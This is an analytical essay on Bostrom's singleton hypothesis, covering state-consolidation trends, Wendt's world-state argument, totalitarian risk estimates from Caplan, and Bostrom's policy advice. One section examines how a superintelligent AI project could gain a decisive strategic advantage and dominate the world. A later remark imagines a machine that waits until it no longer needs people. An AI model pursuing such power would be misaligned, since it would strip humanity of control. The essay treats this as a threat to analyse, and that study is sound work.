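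Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, made a more careful projection from 5,000 years of data. They used an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight. The usual formula divides 1 by the sum of the squares of each state's share. If one state had half the world's land and ten others had 5% each, there would be 11 states but an effective number of only about 3.6. The trend reaches a single state around the year 3700 by area and around the year 5000 by population. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections are not predictions". The number and size of states have often changed greatly within a century, and they expect similar reversals in future.

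The world has been going through one of these reversals. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 99 at the end of 1960, and it has had 193 since 2011. These figures exaggerate the increase in the number of states, because some existing states joined late, such as Japan in 1956 and Switzerland in 2002. But most of the new members were former colonies or parts of states that had broken up.

A few decades of fragmentation show that a trend lasting millennia is little help in predicting the next century, though they do not refute it. The trend also cannot establish that the number of states will fall to one, since an industry may consolidate from a hundred firms to three and then stop. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* applies an idea from the history of cities to the size of political units. Cities seem to reach a maximum size that they cannot exceed until conditions change.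 If the same is true of states, the forecast depends on whether some future change will make it possible to govern the whole world, and past growth is not enough to establish that.

Another problem with Bostrom's version of the trend is that most of the international organizations at the end of his list cannot force their members to obey, whereas chiefdoms and states could. The world could have more and more of these organizations without getting any closer to a singleton.

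Even conquering the whole world might not create a singleton, because the conqueror would still have to keep the conquered territories under control. Carneiro describes this problem in Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia. When Spanish visitors arrived in 1560, one of its subject chiefdoms had stopped paying tribute and broken away. Large chiefdoms often left conquered chiefs in office, and those chiefs looked for chances to escape. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, replaced conquered chiefs with his brothers and sons.

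### Wendt's argument for inevitability

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt tries to explain why the process must end in a world state. He defines a state as an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. A world state could leave its members their own cultures, economies and even armies, as long as it could make binding decisions about the use of force. Such a state might not be a singleton, because it might lack effective control over taxation.

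Wendt thinks two pressures lead towards a world state. The first is military. States with no authority above them have a reason to seek better weapons, which makes war more destructive and a common authority more attractive. But Wendt admits this isn't enough. Nuclear powers that can destroy each other may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Even if all states would be safer under a common authority, they may not trust each other enough to create it.

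The second pressure is the desire for recognition. People want others to accept that they matter and that there are limits on how others may treat them. They sometimes risk their lives for this, and they want it for their nations as well as themselves. Wendt therefore thinks any order that denies some people equal recognition will be unstable in the long run.

He describes five stages. In the first, states accept no limits on what they may do to each other, so they fight until one conquers the other or both are exhausted. In the second, they accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. These wars become more destructive as weapons improve, and citizens become less willing to die in them. In the third, states settle their disputes peacefully, but nobody has a duty to help the victim if one of them turns aggressive.

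Suppose that A and B are at peace and C threatens B. If C conquered B, A would have a hostile power on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to defend B. This leads to the fourth stage, in which all states promise to defend each other. But a state can still withdraw and rearm, and the weak are recognized only as long as the strong choose to recognize them. In the fifth stage, a world state makes recognition enforceable. Wendt accepts that the world may skip stages or slip back. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, far sooner than one would predict from the numerical trends, though he says his argument doesn't depend on the date.

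The last step is the hardest to believe. Great powers, unlike small states, have a lot to lose from a world state, and Wendt calls them arguably the greatest hurdle. He expects them to give in as destructive weapons spread and smaller states ally against them. But they might try to stop the weapons from spreading, or rely on deterrence, which he agrees can make a standoff tolerable. His argument requires every arrangement short of a world state to be unstable, and he doesn't show that a standoff maintained by deterrence is unstable.

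It is also hard to see what would count against the theory. Wendt cites Carneiro's figures showing a decline in the number of states as evidence for it. He also counts decolonization, which increased the number of states, as evidence, because colonized peoples were fighting for recognition and will only join something larger once they have it. This may well explain why the empires fell, but if a fall and a rise in the number of states both support the theory, the number of states cannot be used to test it. Wendt even thinks that an Axis victory in the Second World War would have led back to the same path, because either the conquered peoples would have broken free or the victors would have recognized them and so created a world state.

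Wendt holds that people can choose the route to a world state but not whether they reach one. The political scientist Vaughn Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little except death is beyond human free will. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* argues that past choices affect which institutions are possible later. If so, different routes might lead to different outcomes. These objections damage the claim that a world state is inevitable, but Bostrom claimed only that a singleton was more likely than not.

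### A decisive lead in AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a much faster route. He thought the first project to develop a superintelligent machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Whether it did would depend on how long machines took to go from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it. If this took decades, many projects would probably advance together, but if it took days, the leading project might finish before its rivals could react.

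The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage from a given head start. Suppose two projects make identical progress, but one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

The leader would still have to use its advantage to form a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom noted that it could in theory have tried to create a singleton by threatening its rivals or by bargaining for a strong international authority. It did not create one. He thought a superintelligent machine might be more likely to use its advantage, because it might lack the caution and internal disagreements that hold governments back.

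The main objection is that leads may stay small. Rivals can copy ideas, hire away staff, or buy the same equipment. A small project would also need extraordinary growth to overtake everyone else. Suppose it produces $1 billion a year in a world that produces $100 trillion. If its output grew 1,000-fold while the rest of the world stood still, it would produce about 1% of the total, which is less than the world spends on its armed forces. After 10,000-fold growth, it would produce about 9%. A government might take over the project long before it could seize the world's resources.

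A sudden change in what is valuable could make a lead in AI matter more. If AI research unexpectedly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's wealth might have most of what mattered. If people saw the change coming, they would invest in AI research too, and the company's advantage would be smaller. The AI route to a singleton is therefore most plausible if progress is both very fast and surprising. If it is neither, the singleton hypothesis could still be true, but Bostrom's other reasons would have to support it.

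### What follows from the forecast?

Popular accounts can make Bostrom sound more certain than he was. In Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024), Kenneth Silber wrote that Bostrom hypothesized that humanity is "heading toward a singleton". Silber mentioned that a singleton could be good or bad, but not that Bostrom thought one was only more likely than not to arise. Silber doubted the forecast because space colonies might stay independent, technology might make societies too different to unite, and a singleton's rise would provoke a backlash. These doubts are reasonable, and Bostrom had already allowed for independent colonies and a backlash.

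A forecast can also sound like an aspiration when the forecaster welcomes the outcome. Wendt says his argument does not directly depend on whether a world state is desirable, but adds that he thinks it clearly is. He also advises states to accept international law now to get the best deal in the coming global constitution. Bostrom's 2005 paper likewise contains a forecast and a list of advantages, so a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

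But Bostrom can predict a singleton without recommending one, just as an epidemiologist can predict a pandemic without recommending it. If anything, the more likely a singleton is to form anyway, the less difference trying to create one would make.

The forecast gives people a reason to care which kind of singleton forms. Suppose they could raise the chance that any future singleton would be good from 50% to 60%. This would add six percentage points to the chance of getting a good singleton if the chance of one forming is 60%, but only a tenth of a point if that chance is 1%. Someone who expects most singletons to be bad could use the same forecast as a reason to resist them all.

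Wendt warns that people who believe a world state is inevitable could use this belief to justify war against those who "refuse to see the light". Bostrom's forecast gives less support to such a justification, since he thinks resistance might succeed and might be right.

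## How is a good singleton to be told from a totalitarian one?

Bostrom has warned about world government for as long as he has argued for a singleton, and his 2002 paper *Existential risks* does both. An appendix outlines the argument that only a singleton might be able to control evolution, while the main text lists two kinds of world government among the ways humanity could permanently lose its future.

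### Bad world governments as existential catastrophes

The 2002 paper divides existential risks into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and "whimpers" are slow declines, such as a future in which competition eliminates consciousness. World governments appear in the other two classes, "crunches" and "shrieks". Bostrom defines both in terms of posthumanity, a stage at which technology has extended people's abilities far beyond their present limits.

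In a crunch, human life continues but can never reach that stage. One of Bostrom's examples is a "misguided world government", in which a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and stops technological progress. Surveillance or mind-control technology protects this government from a revolt that might otherwise eventually overthrow it. Bostrom compares it to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a world state keeps its citizens docile with conditioning and drugs. He adds that other static social arrangements could have the same effect.

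In a shriek, humanity becomes posthuman but gets only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom lists as one example a "repressive totalitarian global regime", an intolerant world government that might act on mistaken religious or ethical convictions. A small group could form one if it controlled the first superintelligent machine and chose the machine's goals. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but gave shrieks a "substantial probability". His list of shrieks also includes a takeover by a single uploaded mind, which he used three years later as an example of a singleton.

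These categories measure lost potential, not cruelty. A gentle, democratic world government that banned advanced technology forever, and whose contented citizens kept re-electing it, would be a crunch. A world dictatorship that murdered millions and fell after ten years would not be an existential catastrophe. Someone who doesn't want humanity to become posthuman may see nothing catastrophic about the first government and would certainly prefer it to the second. We therefore can't tell from the categories alone whether a singleton is totalitarian.

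In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) replaced the categories "crunches" and "shrieks" with "permanent stagnation" and "flawed realization". A stable global regime that blocks new technology is an example of stagnation, though he thinks that the longer stagnation would have to last, the more likely something is to end it. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches the highest feasible level of technology but can never put it to good use. He includes in this category a future in which humanity splits into competing factions and loses its last good chance to form a singleton. On his account, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe by forming the wrong singleton or by failing to form any.

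### The marks of a good singleton

In 2005 Bostrom listed the advantages of a singleton "of a good type", but he never defined that type. His scattered remarks suggest four ways to recognize one: it is internally diverse, its inhabitants or their elected representatives make the decisions, it has few functions, and it leaves room for experimentation.

A world with all these features would be very different from a totalitarian one. But the features are outcomes, and Bostrom names few institutions that would produce them. He mentions elected representatives but doesn't say who would count the votes or command the police, or what people could do if the government cancelled an election. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and elections by secret ballot, but Stalin's worst purges began soon after it was adopted.

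A bad singleton could also show some of these signs. A dictator who doesn't care what people eat, sing or wear could allow great variety in all three. A machine that nobody notices in daily life might be protecting everyone, or it might be waiting until it no longer needs them.

*Singleton*, the forum post on one-world governments, sets a simpler standard by calling a singleton acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today. The author chose this modest test because people with very different ideals can agree that a democratic singleton would be better than a despotic one. The test makes it easier to ask how probable an acceptable singleton is, but it too describes the result.

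### Why a bad singleton is worse than a bad state

States go bad too, as Bostrom points out, but when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. The damage may also last longer, because a singleton, unlike a state, has no neighbours.

Bostrom lists several ways in which neighbours limit the damage done by a badly run state. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors. Other states may invade it or intervene in its affairs. Some of its people may leave. Inventions and scientific discoveries made elsewhere may eventually reach those who stay, and seeing a more successful society may inspire them to reform their own or to revolt. None of this could happen in a bad singleton, which would have no neighbours. He thinks a singleton could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control became good enough to prevent all internal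 challenges.

*Singleton* asks how much such pressures have mattered in the past. Would the communist governments of eastern Europe have fallen if so many of their people had not left? Would Britain have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France? The paper suggests that without that example Britain might have changed faster, or not at all.

The post suggests studying isolated societies, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. The comparison is imperfect, but the author knows of no large, isolated, modern democracy to use instead. Still, it is suggestive that the shogunate fell within fifteen years of American warships arriving and forcing it to open its ports.

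Having a freer neighbour does not always end totalitarian rule. North Korea has remained totalitarian for more than seventy years despite bordering South Korea, one of the world's most successful democracies. Neighbours can also act as a corrective only if at least one of them is better. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three equally oppressive superstates divide most of the world, so nobody has anywhere to flee. A divided world could therefore also fall under lasting tyranny, though the tyrants would have to succeed in several places at once.

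Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately maintaining different societies within itself. This would restore some of the variety lost under a single government. If one province of a world federation ruined its economy, its people could move to another province or copy that province's policies, and the federal government could step in if their own province began to persecute them.

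But these remedies work only when the problem is in a province. If the federal government itself turns bad, people cannot escape it by moving to another province, and no outsider can intervene. It could also abolish the differences between the provinces, since they are independent only as long as it allows them to be.

### Can people correct a singleton they cannot overthrow?

Bostrom's definition seems to make the problem worse, because a singleton can defeat any internal threat to its supremacy. In 2004 he wrote that a stable singleton would have to ensure that "no internal challenges to its constitution could arise". If a singleton becomes tyrannical, the people who try to reform it may count as such a challenge.

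One reply is that a constitution can be secure even when voters can remove the people who govern under it. In 1864 the United States held a presidential election while fighting a war to stop eleven states from seceding. For a while Abraham Lincoln expected to lose. If he had, the government would have changed but the constitution would have remained in force. A world republic could likewise be strong enough to defeat every rebellion and still let its voters dismiss its leaders every four years.

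This reply is correct as far as the definition goes. The two powers belong to the singleton as a whole, and an election held under its own rules does not threaten its supremacy, so a singleton can be a democracy. But the reply applies only where one can separate the office from the person in it. An election could not remove a world dictator, or a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals that was so powerful nobody could thwart its plans. A universal moral code has no officials to dismiss, and everybody who still followed it would treat anyone who argued for changing it worse.

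Even in a republic, someone has to decide what counts as a threat to the constitution. A president who controls the police and the surveillance system has an obvious motive to count the opposition as a threat. This can happen in any country, but there, unlike under a singleton, the opposition may be able to organize from abroad, and foreign journalists may report what local ones cannot.

Two readers debated the point in the comments on a 2005 Econlib post by the economist Bryan Caplan. James said that governments already disregard their constitutions, and he expected officials to do so far more readily if their subjects could not leave. Herb Kahler replied that institutions with balanced powers would at least hamper a would-be despot. He also argued that a world government would have no foreign enemies to use as an excuse for emergency powers, and no large army for a despot to take over.

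Kahler is right that foreign enemies are useful to despots, but despots can also find enemies at home, as Stalin did among the richer peasants. His point about the army raises a problem for anyone who wants a singleton. A world federation with only a small police force would be harder to turn into a dictatorship, but it might be unable to stop a large province from breaking away, and then it would not be a singleton. A singleton therefore needs forces strong enough to protect its constitution from rebels, and some way to prevent a ruler from using those forces against it.

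The constitution could also be wrong to begin with, and if nobody can change it, its mistakes will last as long as it does. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have since emphasized this danger of lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. But if a simple majority can change the constitution, that majority could vote for tyranny. Most democracies compromise by making their constitutions difficult but not impossible to amend, and a world republic could do the same.

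In his 2012 paper, Bostrom gives a reason to leave the future open to correction. He thinks people may be deeply confused about what is valuable. Even if a reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, and everyone agreed on one, they could unknowingly choose a terribly flawed one. He therefore puts great value on keeping, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognize what is good and steer towards it.

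This suggests a better test than the marks of a good singleton or how pleasant it is at the start. The test is whether a singleton's inhabitants could discover that it had made a serious mistake, say so safely, and make it change course. The society in *Brave New World* fails this test even though most of its citizens are happy. A dull, bureaucratic world republic might pass. Bostrom does not apply the idea to singletons in this way, but it fits his reasons for wanting to avoid existential catastrophe.

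Bostrom thinks the probability of "subsequent ruination", in which a good start goes wrong later, might be extremely low if humanity reaches technological maturity in good order. He reasons that space colonies would protect humanity from disasters on one planet, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a superintelligent civilization could foresee dangers and plan for them. These are good reasons to expect fewer accidents but weaker reasons to expect a government to stay honest, because a government that wanted to entrench itself could use the same foresight and planning to do so.

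### Kant's universal monarchy

Kant raised a similar objection in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred a world of separate states, despite the danger of war, to one in which a single power had outgrown and absorbed the rest. He thought a universal monarchy would decay into despotism and then anarchy as its laws lost their force over distance. He wanted peace to come from a balance among vigorous competitors, and believed that differences of language and religion helped keep nations from merging.

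In Kant's day, an order from Paris or St Petersburg could take weeks to reach the edge of the empire, and the ruler might never find out whether anyone had obeyed it. A government with instant communications can apply its laws just as well on the other side of the world. This weakens Kant's reason for thinking that a world government must become a despotism, but also his reason for thinking that the despotism would collapse. If a world government became despotic for some other reason, such as its leaders' ambition, it might not fall apart as Kant predicted, and Bostrom's fear of a permanent tyranny would apply.

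Kant also objected only to some forms of world government. He accepted that a world republic was the right idea in theory, but he thought states would refuse to join one. His objection therefore counts more strongly against a singleton that one power creates by overcoming the others, for example after gaining a decisive technological lead, than against a federation that people join by consent.

### Caplan's estimate of the totalitarian threat

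Caplan argued against political unification in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Bostrom edited the book with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and Caplan's reference list includes *What is a Singleton?*.

Caplan notes that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before losing a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. In the extracts he posted on Econlib, Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. If it was luck, future totalitarians might learn to make their regimes last longer.

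Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime survives if it can keep producing leaders who believe in it. This is difficult while freer countries exist. If the regime lets its future leaders travel, read foreign books and study foreign methods, some of them will stop believing in it. If it isolates them, it will fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would not face this choice, because it would have no rivals and no foreign influences to keep out. It also could not lose a war to another state. He concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that makes succession easier. For example, a government with complete control over babies' genes could breed a population too docile to resist.

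Some dictatorships have solved the problem of succession without new technology. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) examined 258 non-monarchic autocrats who ruled after the Second World War. Where the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from the party too. Where the elite had no experience of choosing a ruler through a party, it accepted the ruler's son to avoid a leadership struggle. Most autocracies are not totalitarian, but North Korea is, and power there has passed from father to son twice. It has also become far poorer than South Korea, as Caplan's argument would predict. A regime with outside rivals may therefore be able to isolate itself but fall behind them economically, while a world regime would have no rivals to fall behind.

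Caplan then estimates how likely it is that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
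| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

These are Caplan's personal estimates. He admits that they involve guesswork and says nobody has definitive numbers. He gives them because a figure is clearer than a word like "serious" and forces people to say how much new evidence changes their minds.

We can at least check whether Caplan's estimates are consistent. If world government would bring a 25% risk of totalitarianism and the overall risk is only 5%, the chance of world government can be at most 20%, because 20% of 25% is 5%. Yet in the same chapter Caplan writes that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If he gave that a 60% chance, his overall risk would have to be at least 15%. Either he meant "likely" loosely or one of his numbers is wrong. The 20% limit fits better with Taagepera and Nemčok's projection of the historical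 trend, which does not reach a single world state until long after Caplan's thousand years.

The jump from 0.1% to 25% also exaggerates how much danger a peaceful union would create. Caplan's 25% includes cases where a totalitarian power conquers every other country, so totalitarianism leads to world government rather than resulting from it. The risk from a federation that democracies formed by treaty could be much lower, but he gives no separate figure for it.

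80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, later published a more optimistic estimate. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The overall risk could be this low even if a world government would be dangerous. For example, if there were a 4% chance of a world government and a 25% chance that it would become a lasting tyranny, the overall risk from this source would be only 1%.

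Caplan also gives reasons besides the risk of totalitarianism to keep governments separate. Competing governments have to treat people reasonably well or lose them and their money to other countries. If countries try different policies, it is easier to see which ones work. He adds that countries can get most of the economic benefits of integration without a common government, since any of them can adopt free trade on its own. A loose world federation might keep much of this competition, but a centralized one would not.

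He directs his warning partly at people who worry about global catastrophes. In a passage he reproduced on Econlib (2008), he wrote that exaggerated fears of doom might become the excuse for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He argued that the history of totalitarianism shows the value of moderation, because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people believed, and some cures were worse than the problems. But he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and that anyone frightened by his chapter was taking him too seriously.

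### When would a singleton reduce the total risk?

Caplan's warning can't settle the matter, because a singleton might prevent enough other catastrophes, such as a war after an arms race, to make up for the added risk of tyranny. Some invented numbers show what that depends on.

Suppose a divided world has a 20% risk of a catastrophe caused by a failure to coordinate and a 1% risk of permanent tyranny, and that a singleton would cut the first risk to 5%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the divided world's total risk is 21%. A singleton therefore reduces the total only if its own risk of becoming a permanent tyranny is below 16%.

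If tyranny is twice as bad as the other catastrophe, it should count double. The divided world then scores 20 + 2 × 1 = 22, and the singleton scores 5 plus twice its risk of tyranny, so that risk has to be below 8.5%. More generally, if tyranny is *w* times as bad, the highest acceptable risk is

1% + (15% ÷ *w*).

If tyranny is ten times as bad, the limit is 2.5%. It approaches 1% as *w* increases, so for someone who fears tyranny above everything else, a singleton would have to be almost as safe from it as a divided world. Caplan leans that way. He notes that three-quarters of Cambodians survived three years under the Khmer Rouge, but thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Someone who thinks people under a tyranny could still have lives worth living, or might one day escape, could set *w* at one half, which would raise the limit to 31%.

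The calculation also shows that a safeguard changes the decision only if it lowers the risk from above the limit to below it. *Singleton* makes this point about government transparency. If transparency makes a singleton safer, that is a reason to want any singleton to be transparent, but not necessarily a reason to want a singleton at all. Suppose that transparency would reduce the risk of tyranny from 12% to 8%. That would change the decision if the limit were 8.5%, but not if it were 16%, because the singleton would already be worth having at a 12% risk.

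The assumed benefit may be too large. A reader of the same post objected that a world government would not end today's conflicts between states, because they might return as conflicts between groups inside it, including wars of secession. If a singleton reduced the risk of a coordination catastrophe only to 12%, its risk of tyranny would have to be below 9% even if all catastrophes were equally bad.

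The singleton does badly on Caplan's conditional figures, which put the risk of tyranny at 0.1% in a divided world and 25% in a united one. The total risk is then 20.1% in the divided world and 30% in the united one. The singleton is preferable only if its risk of tyranny is below 15.1%, or below 7.6% if tyranny counts double. To justify a singleton with a 25% risk of tyranny, one would have to think that it reduced the other risk by about 25 percentage points, for example from 30% to 5%.

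This result depends on the period, however. Caplan's figures cover regimes that emerge within a thousand years, so the other risks must cover the same period. If 20% and 5% were instead the risks per century, the chance of a coordination catastrophe over ten centuries would be about 89% in the divided world and 40% under the singleton. Even with a 25% risk of tyranny, the singleton would then have the lower total, at 65%. If tyranny counted double, the two totals would be almost equal.

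A 20% risk per century would be high for failures of coordination alone. In 2012 Bostrom wrote that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%, though he stressed that these were subjective judgments. That total includes risks that better coordination would not reduce. The rate also seems unlikely to stay the same for a thousand years. Someone who expects the danger to pass within a century or two has much less reason to accept a form of government that might last forever.

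All these calculations begin with a singleton already in place, and creating one could be dangerous. Bostrom mentions in particular the danger that one nation or group might try to impose it by force while its opponents were still powerful. Suppose that the transition has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as the others. The total risk of choosing the singleton is then

10% + 90% × (5% + the risk of tyranny).

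This is below 21% only if the risk of tyranny is below about 7%, rather than 16%. If tyranny counts double, the limit falls to about 4%. If the transition has more than about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, even a singleton that could never become a tyranny is not worth attempting.

The attempt could also fail. Suppose it has a 50% chance of producing a singleton, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 40% chance of leaving the world as divided as before. The risk of tyranny would then have to be below 0.2%.

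How a singleton is created may also affect how it turns out. *Singleton* reports an impression that governments are especially likely to get worse after a dramatic or violent change, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. It calls this an informal picture that needs proper study. If the picture is right, a singleton created by conquest would have both a more dangerous transition and a higher risk of tyranny afterwards, while one that grew slowly out of treaties might be safer in both respects. But Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton can be dangerous too. If opponents were ready to go to war to stop one that was already forming peacefully, the 10% would belong on their side of the comparison.

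## What did Bostrom recommend doing?

Bostrom has given practical advice about global catastrophes since 2002, and some of it is drastic. For example, he has told states to be ready to attack a country that refuses to regulate a sufficiently dangerous technology. But in his main writings on the subject, he never tells anyone to set up a singleton now.

We can sort Bostrom's statements into five kinds to see how close he comes to recommending global rule: definitions, forecasts, pro tanto reasons, conditional recommendations and outright recommendations. People can accept a definition or a forecast without doing anything about it. A pro tanto reason counts in favor of an action but can be outweighed. A conditional recommendation is advice to act if something turns out to be true, such as "If the river reaches the bridge, leave town." Someone who follows that advice may never have to leave.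 An outright recommendation, such as "Leave town," has no such condition.

### 2002: an international security system

Bostrom ended *Existential risks* with a list of recommendations that he called tentative. One was to create a framework for international action. Everyone benefits when the risk of extinction falls, whether or not they helped to reduce it, so he wanted a system that would share the cost fairly or, if that was impossible, one that would still get the work done.

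He also thought that many existential risks were beyond the power of one country, or even most countries, to reduce. For example, a ban by most countries on a destructive form of nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would provide little safety if a few less scrupulous countries developed it anyway.

Paying those countries to join might not work either, because each has a reason to hold out for more. Suppose 100 countries would each gain $10 billion from a treaty that works only if all of them sign. If two refuse to sign for less than $600 billion each, the other 98 would have to pay $1.2 trillion for a treaty worth $980 billion to them. The treaty would then fail, even though all 100 countries would have gained from it.

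His most ambitious outright recommendation was a gradual shift from seeking national security through "unilateral strength" to "creating an integrated international security system". The system should be able to prevent arms races and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He did not say which policies would be most likely to achieve this.

Such a system would not have to be a singleton. It might control weapons and leave taxation and borders to states. But to prevent an arms race between great powers, it would have to overrule them on weapons, the matter they guard most closely. A system that could do this reliably would have much of the power Bostrom requires of a singleton.

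The context gives some support to reading the security system as a first step towards a singleton. Just before this recommendation, Bostrom wrote that several dangers might require a coordinated global strategy, including the danger that evolution might eliminate what people value. In the appendix, he suggested that only a singleton might be able to prevent that. However, he did not make this connection himself, and the only tasks he gave the system were to prevent arms races and proliferation.

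### Preemptive force as a last resort

Bostrom also recommended that states "retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". He thought broad agreement among states would take a long time and often be impossible, so a powerful state or coalition might have to act without it.

His example begins with a laboratory that has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of solid objects to an exact design. People already know that tiny self-replicating robots that could destroy the biosphere will be much easier to build than a defence against them. Designs for the robots may be on the internet. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers too, because scientists have published most of the research. Bostrom concludes that a rogue state, a hate group or a lone psychopath will eventually release the robots unless someone stops assemblers from spreading until a defence is ready.

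In this situation, Bostrom would have states effectively limit the use of assemblers and monitor compliance, though they would not need to ban them. Participating states would first put pressure on countries that refused to join and, if all persuasion failed, would have to use or threaten force. He calls this "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". He would treat a country's decision to develop the technology without enough regulation as an act of aggression, even if the country had attacked nobody, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

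Bostrom attaches strict conditions to such an attack. Inaction must be very likely to lead to an existential catastrophe, and persuasion must have failed. The attack must be strong enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, but no stronger. It may also be right to compensate the people of the attacked country, many of whom would have had little or no responsibility for what their leaders did.

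Bostrom unconditionally recommends being ready to use force, but recommends using it only under certain conditions. Being ready includes discussing the ethics in advance, because democracies may otherwise be unable to act until they have seen the danger demonstrated, and with a technology like this the demonstration might kill everyone.

The main weakness of the proposal is that Bostrom does not say who should decide whether the conditions hold. A state could sincerely believe that they do and be wrong. Suppose that each of the nine states with nuclear weapons has a 5% chance of making this mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them will make it is

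1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom mentioned a general problem that he and two co-authors had named the "unilateralist's curse". If enough people can each take a step on their own, someone is likely to take it even when it is very unwise. He was thinking of scientists who might publish weapons designs, but the same reasoning applies to preemptive attacks. This is a reason to want a common authority to decide when force is justified, although that authority could also make mistakes.

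Preemptive action of this kind is a policy for a world without a singleton, because a singleton could enforce the regulations itself. Attacking a laboratory would not create a singleton, since the attackers could destroy it without gaining control of the world. But a coalition that had to enforce limits on assemblers everywhere for decades would need inspectors and overwhelming force, and might find it hard to give them up.

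### 2004 and 2005: reasons without instructions

In his paper on evolution, Bostrom writes of the peace that a winning alliance might impose after a war over resources: "We could reach the same destination more directly". He means by creating a singleton without fighting the war. He is comparing two routes to the same outcome without recommending that outcome, though the sentence may look like a proposal out of context.

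Bostrom ends the version on his website, which he revised after 2004, by cautioning that nobody knows whether evolution will lead to a bad future by default. He adds that even if it will, and only a singleton could prevent this, "it is a separate question what policies it makes sense to promote" now. A singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, such as the risk of an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent.

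This caveat matters because a singleton could be necessary eventually but unwise to create today. If unchecked competition would become dangerous only in 500 years, people could spend the first 400 learning how to build a world government that does not become a tyranny. They would lose that time if they created a singleton early.

If Bostrom's other remarks about timing are right, however, waiting also has risks. He thought selection among uploads might take effect soon after they appeared. In 2002 he also wrote that a race to colonize space might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so choices made in the near term could decide the outcome. He never says how to balance these risks against the risk of acting too early.

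In 2005, Bostrom described the problems that a singleton could solve as "one reason for favoring the development of a singleton (of a good type)". The word "development" suggests a reason to create a singleton, not just to welcome one that happens to form. But he called it only one reason, and his next section covers the disadvantages.

Besides the dangers of tyranny and of a violent transition, Bostrom mentions that some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy. Whether this burden would outweigh the benefits of coordination depends on the singleton's structure and technology, and on how serious the problems are that only a singleton can solve. He doesn't estimate the burden or the benefits, or tell the reader what to do.

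### 2014: collaboration and the common good

*Superintelligence* contains more direct advice, but mostly about how to develop AI. Bostrom wanted AI projects to collaborate. He thought this would make them less hurried, leave more time for safety, reduce the danger of conflict and lead to a fairer distribution of the benefits.

He also proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and only in accordance with widely shared ethical ideals. Existing law already allows a company to honour this in part by promising to share its profits with everyone if they exceed some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year.

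The principle is an outright recommendation about whom superintelligence should benefit, but it leaves open who should govern. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might be able to form a singleton. The principle would matter most in that case, because no outsider could force the project to share anything.

### Keeping the option of a singleton

Bostrom came closer to recommending a singleton in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), a paper he wrote with his Oxford colleagues Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. The three considered how governments should prepare if superintelligence might arrive this century. They looked for ways the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people with many different political theories, rather than defending one theory. For example, should someone give economic equality more or less importance in a world with superintelligent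 machines than they give it today?

One of their proposed goals is "conditional stabilization", which means that someone should be able to take drastic measures in time if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination. They write that this might require "a feasible option (for some actor or actors) to establish a singleton". They list intensive global surveillance and strict suppression of dangerous technology or knowledge as alternatives.

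This recommendation applies only if drastic measures are needed to prevent a coming catastrophe and a singleton is the best measure available. But the preparations are not conditional in the same way, because the option of creating a singleton has to exist before anyone knows whether those conditions will hold.

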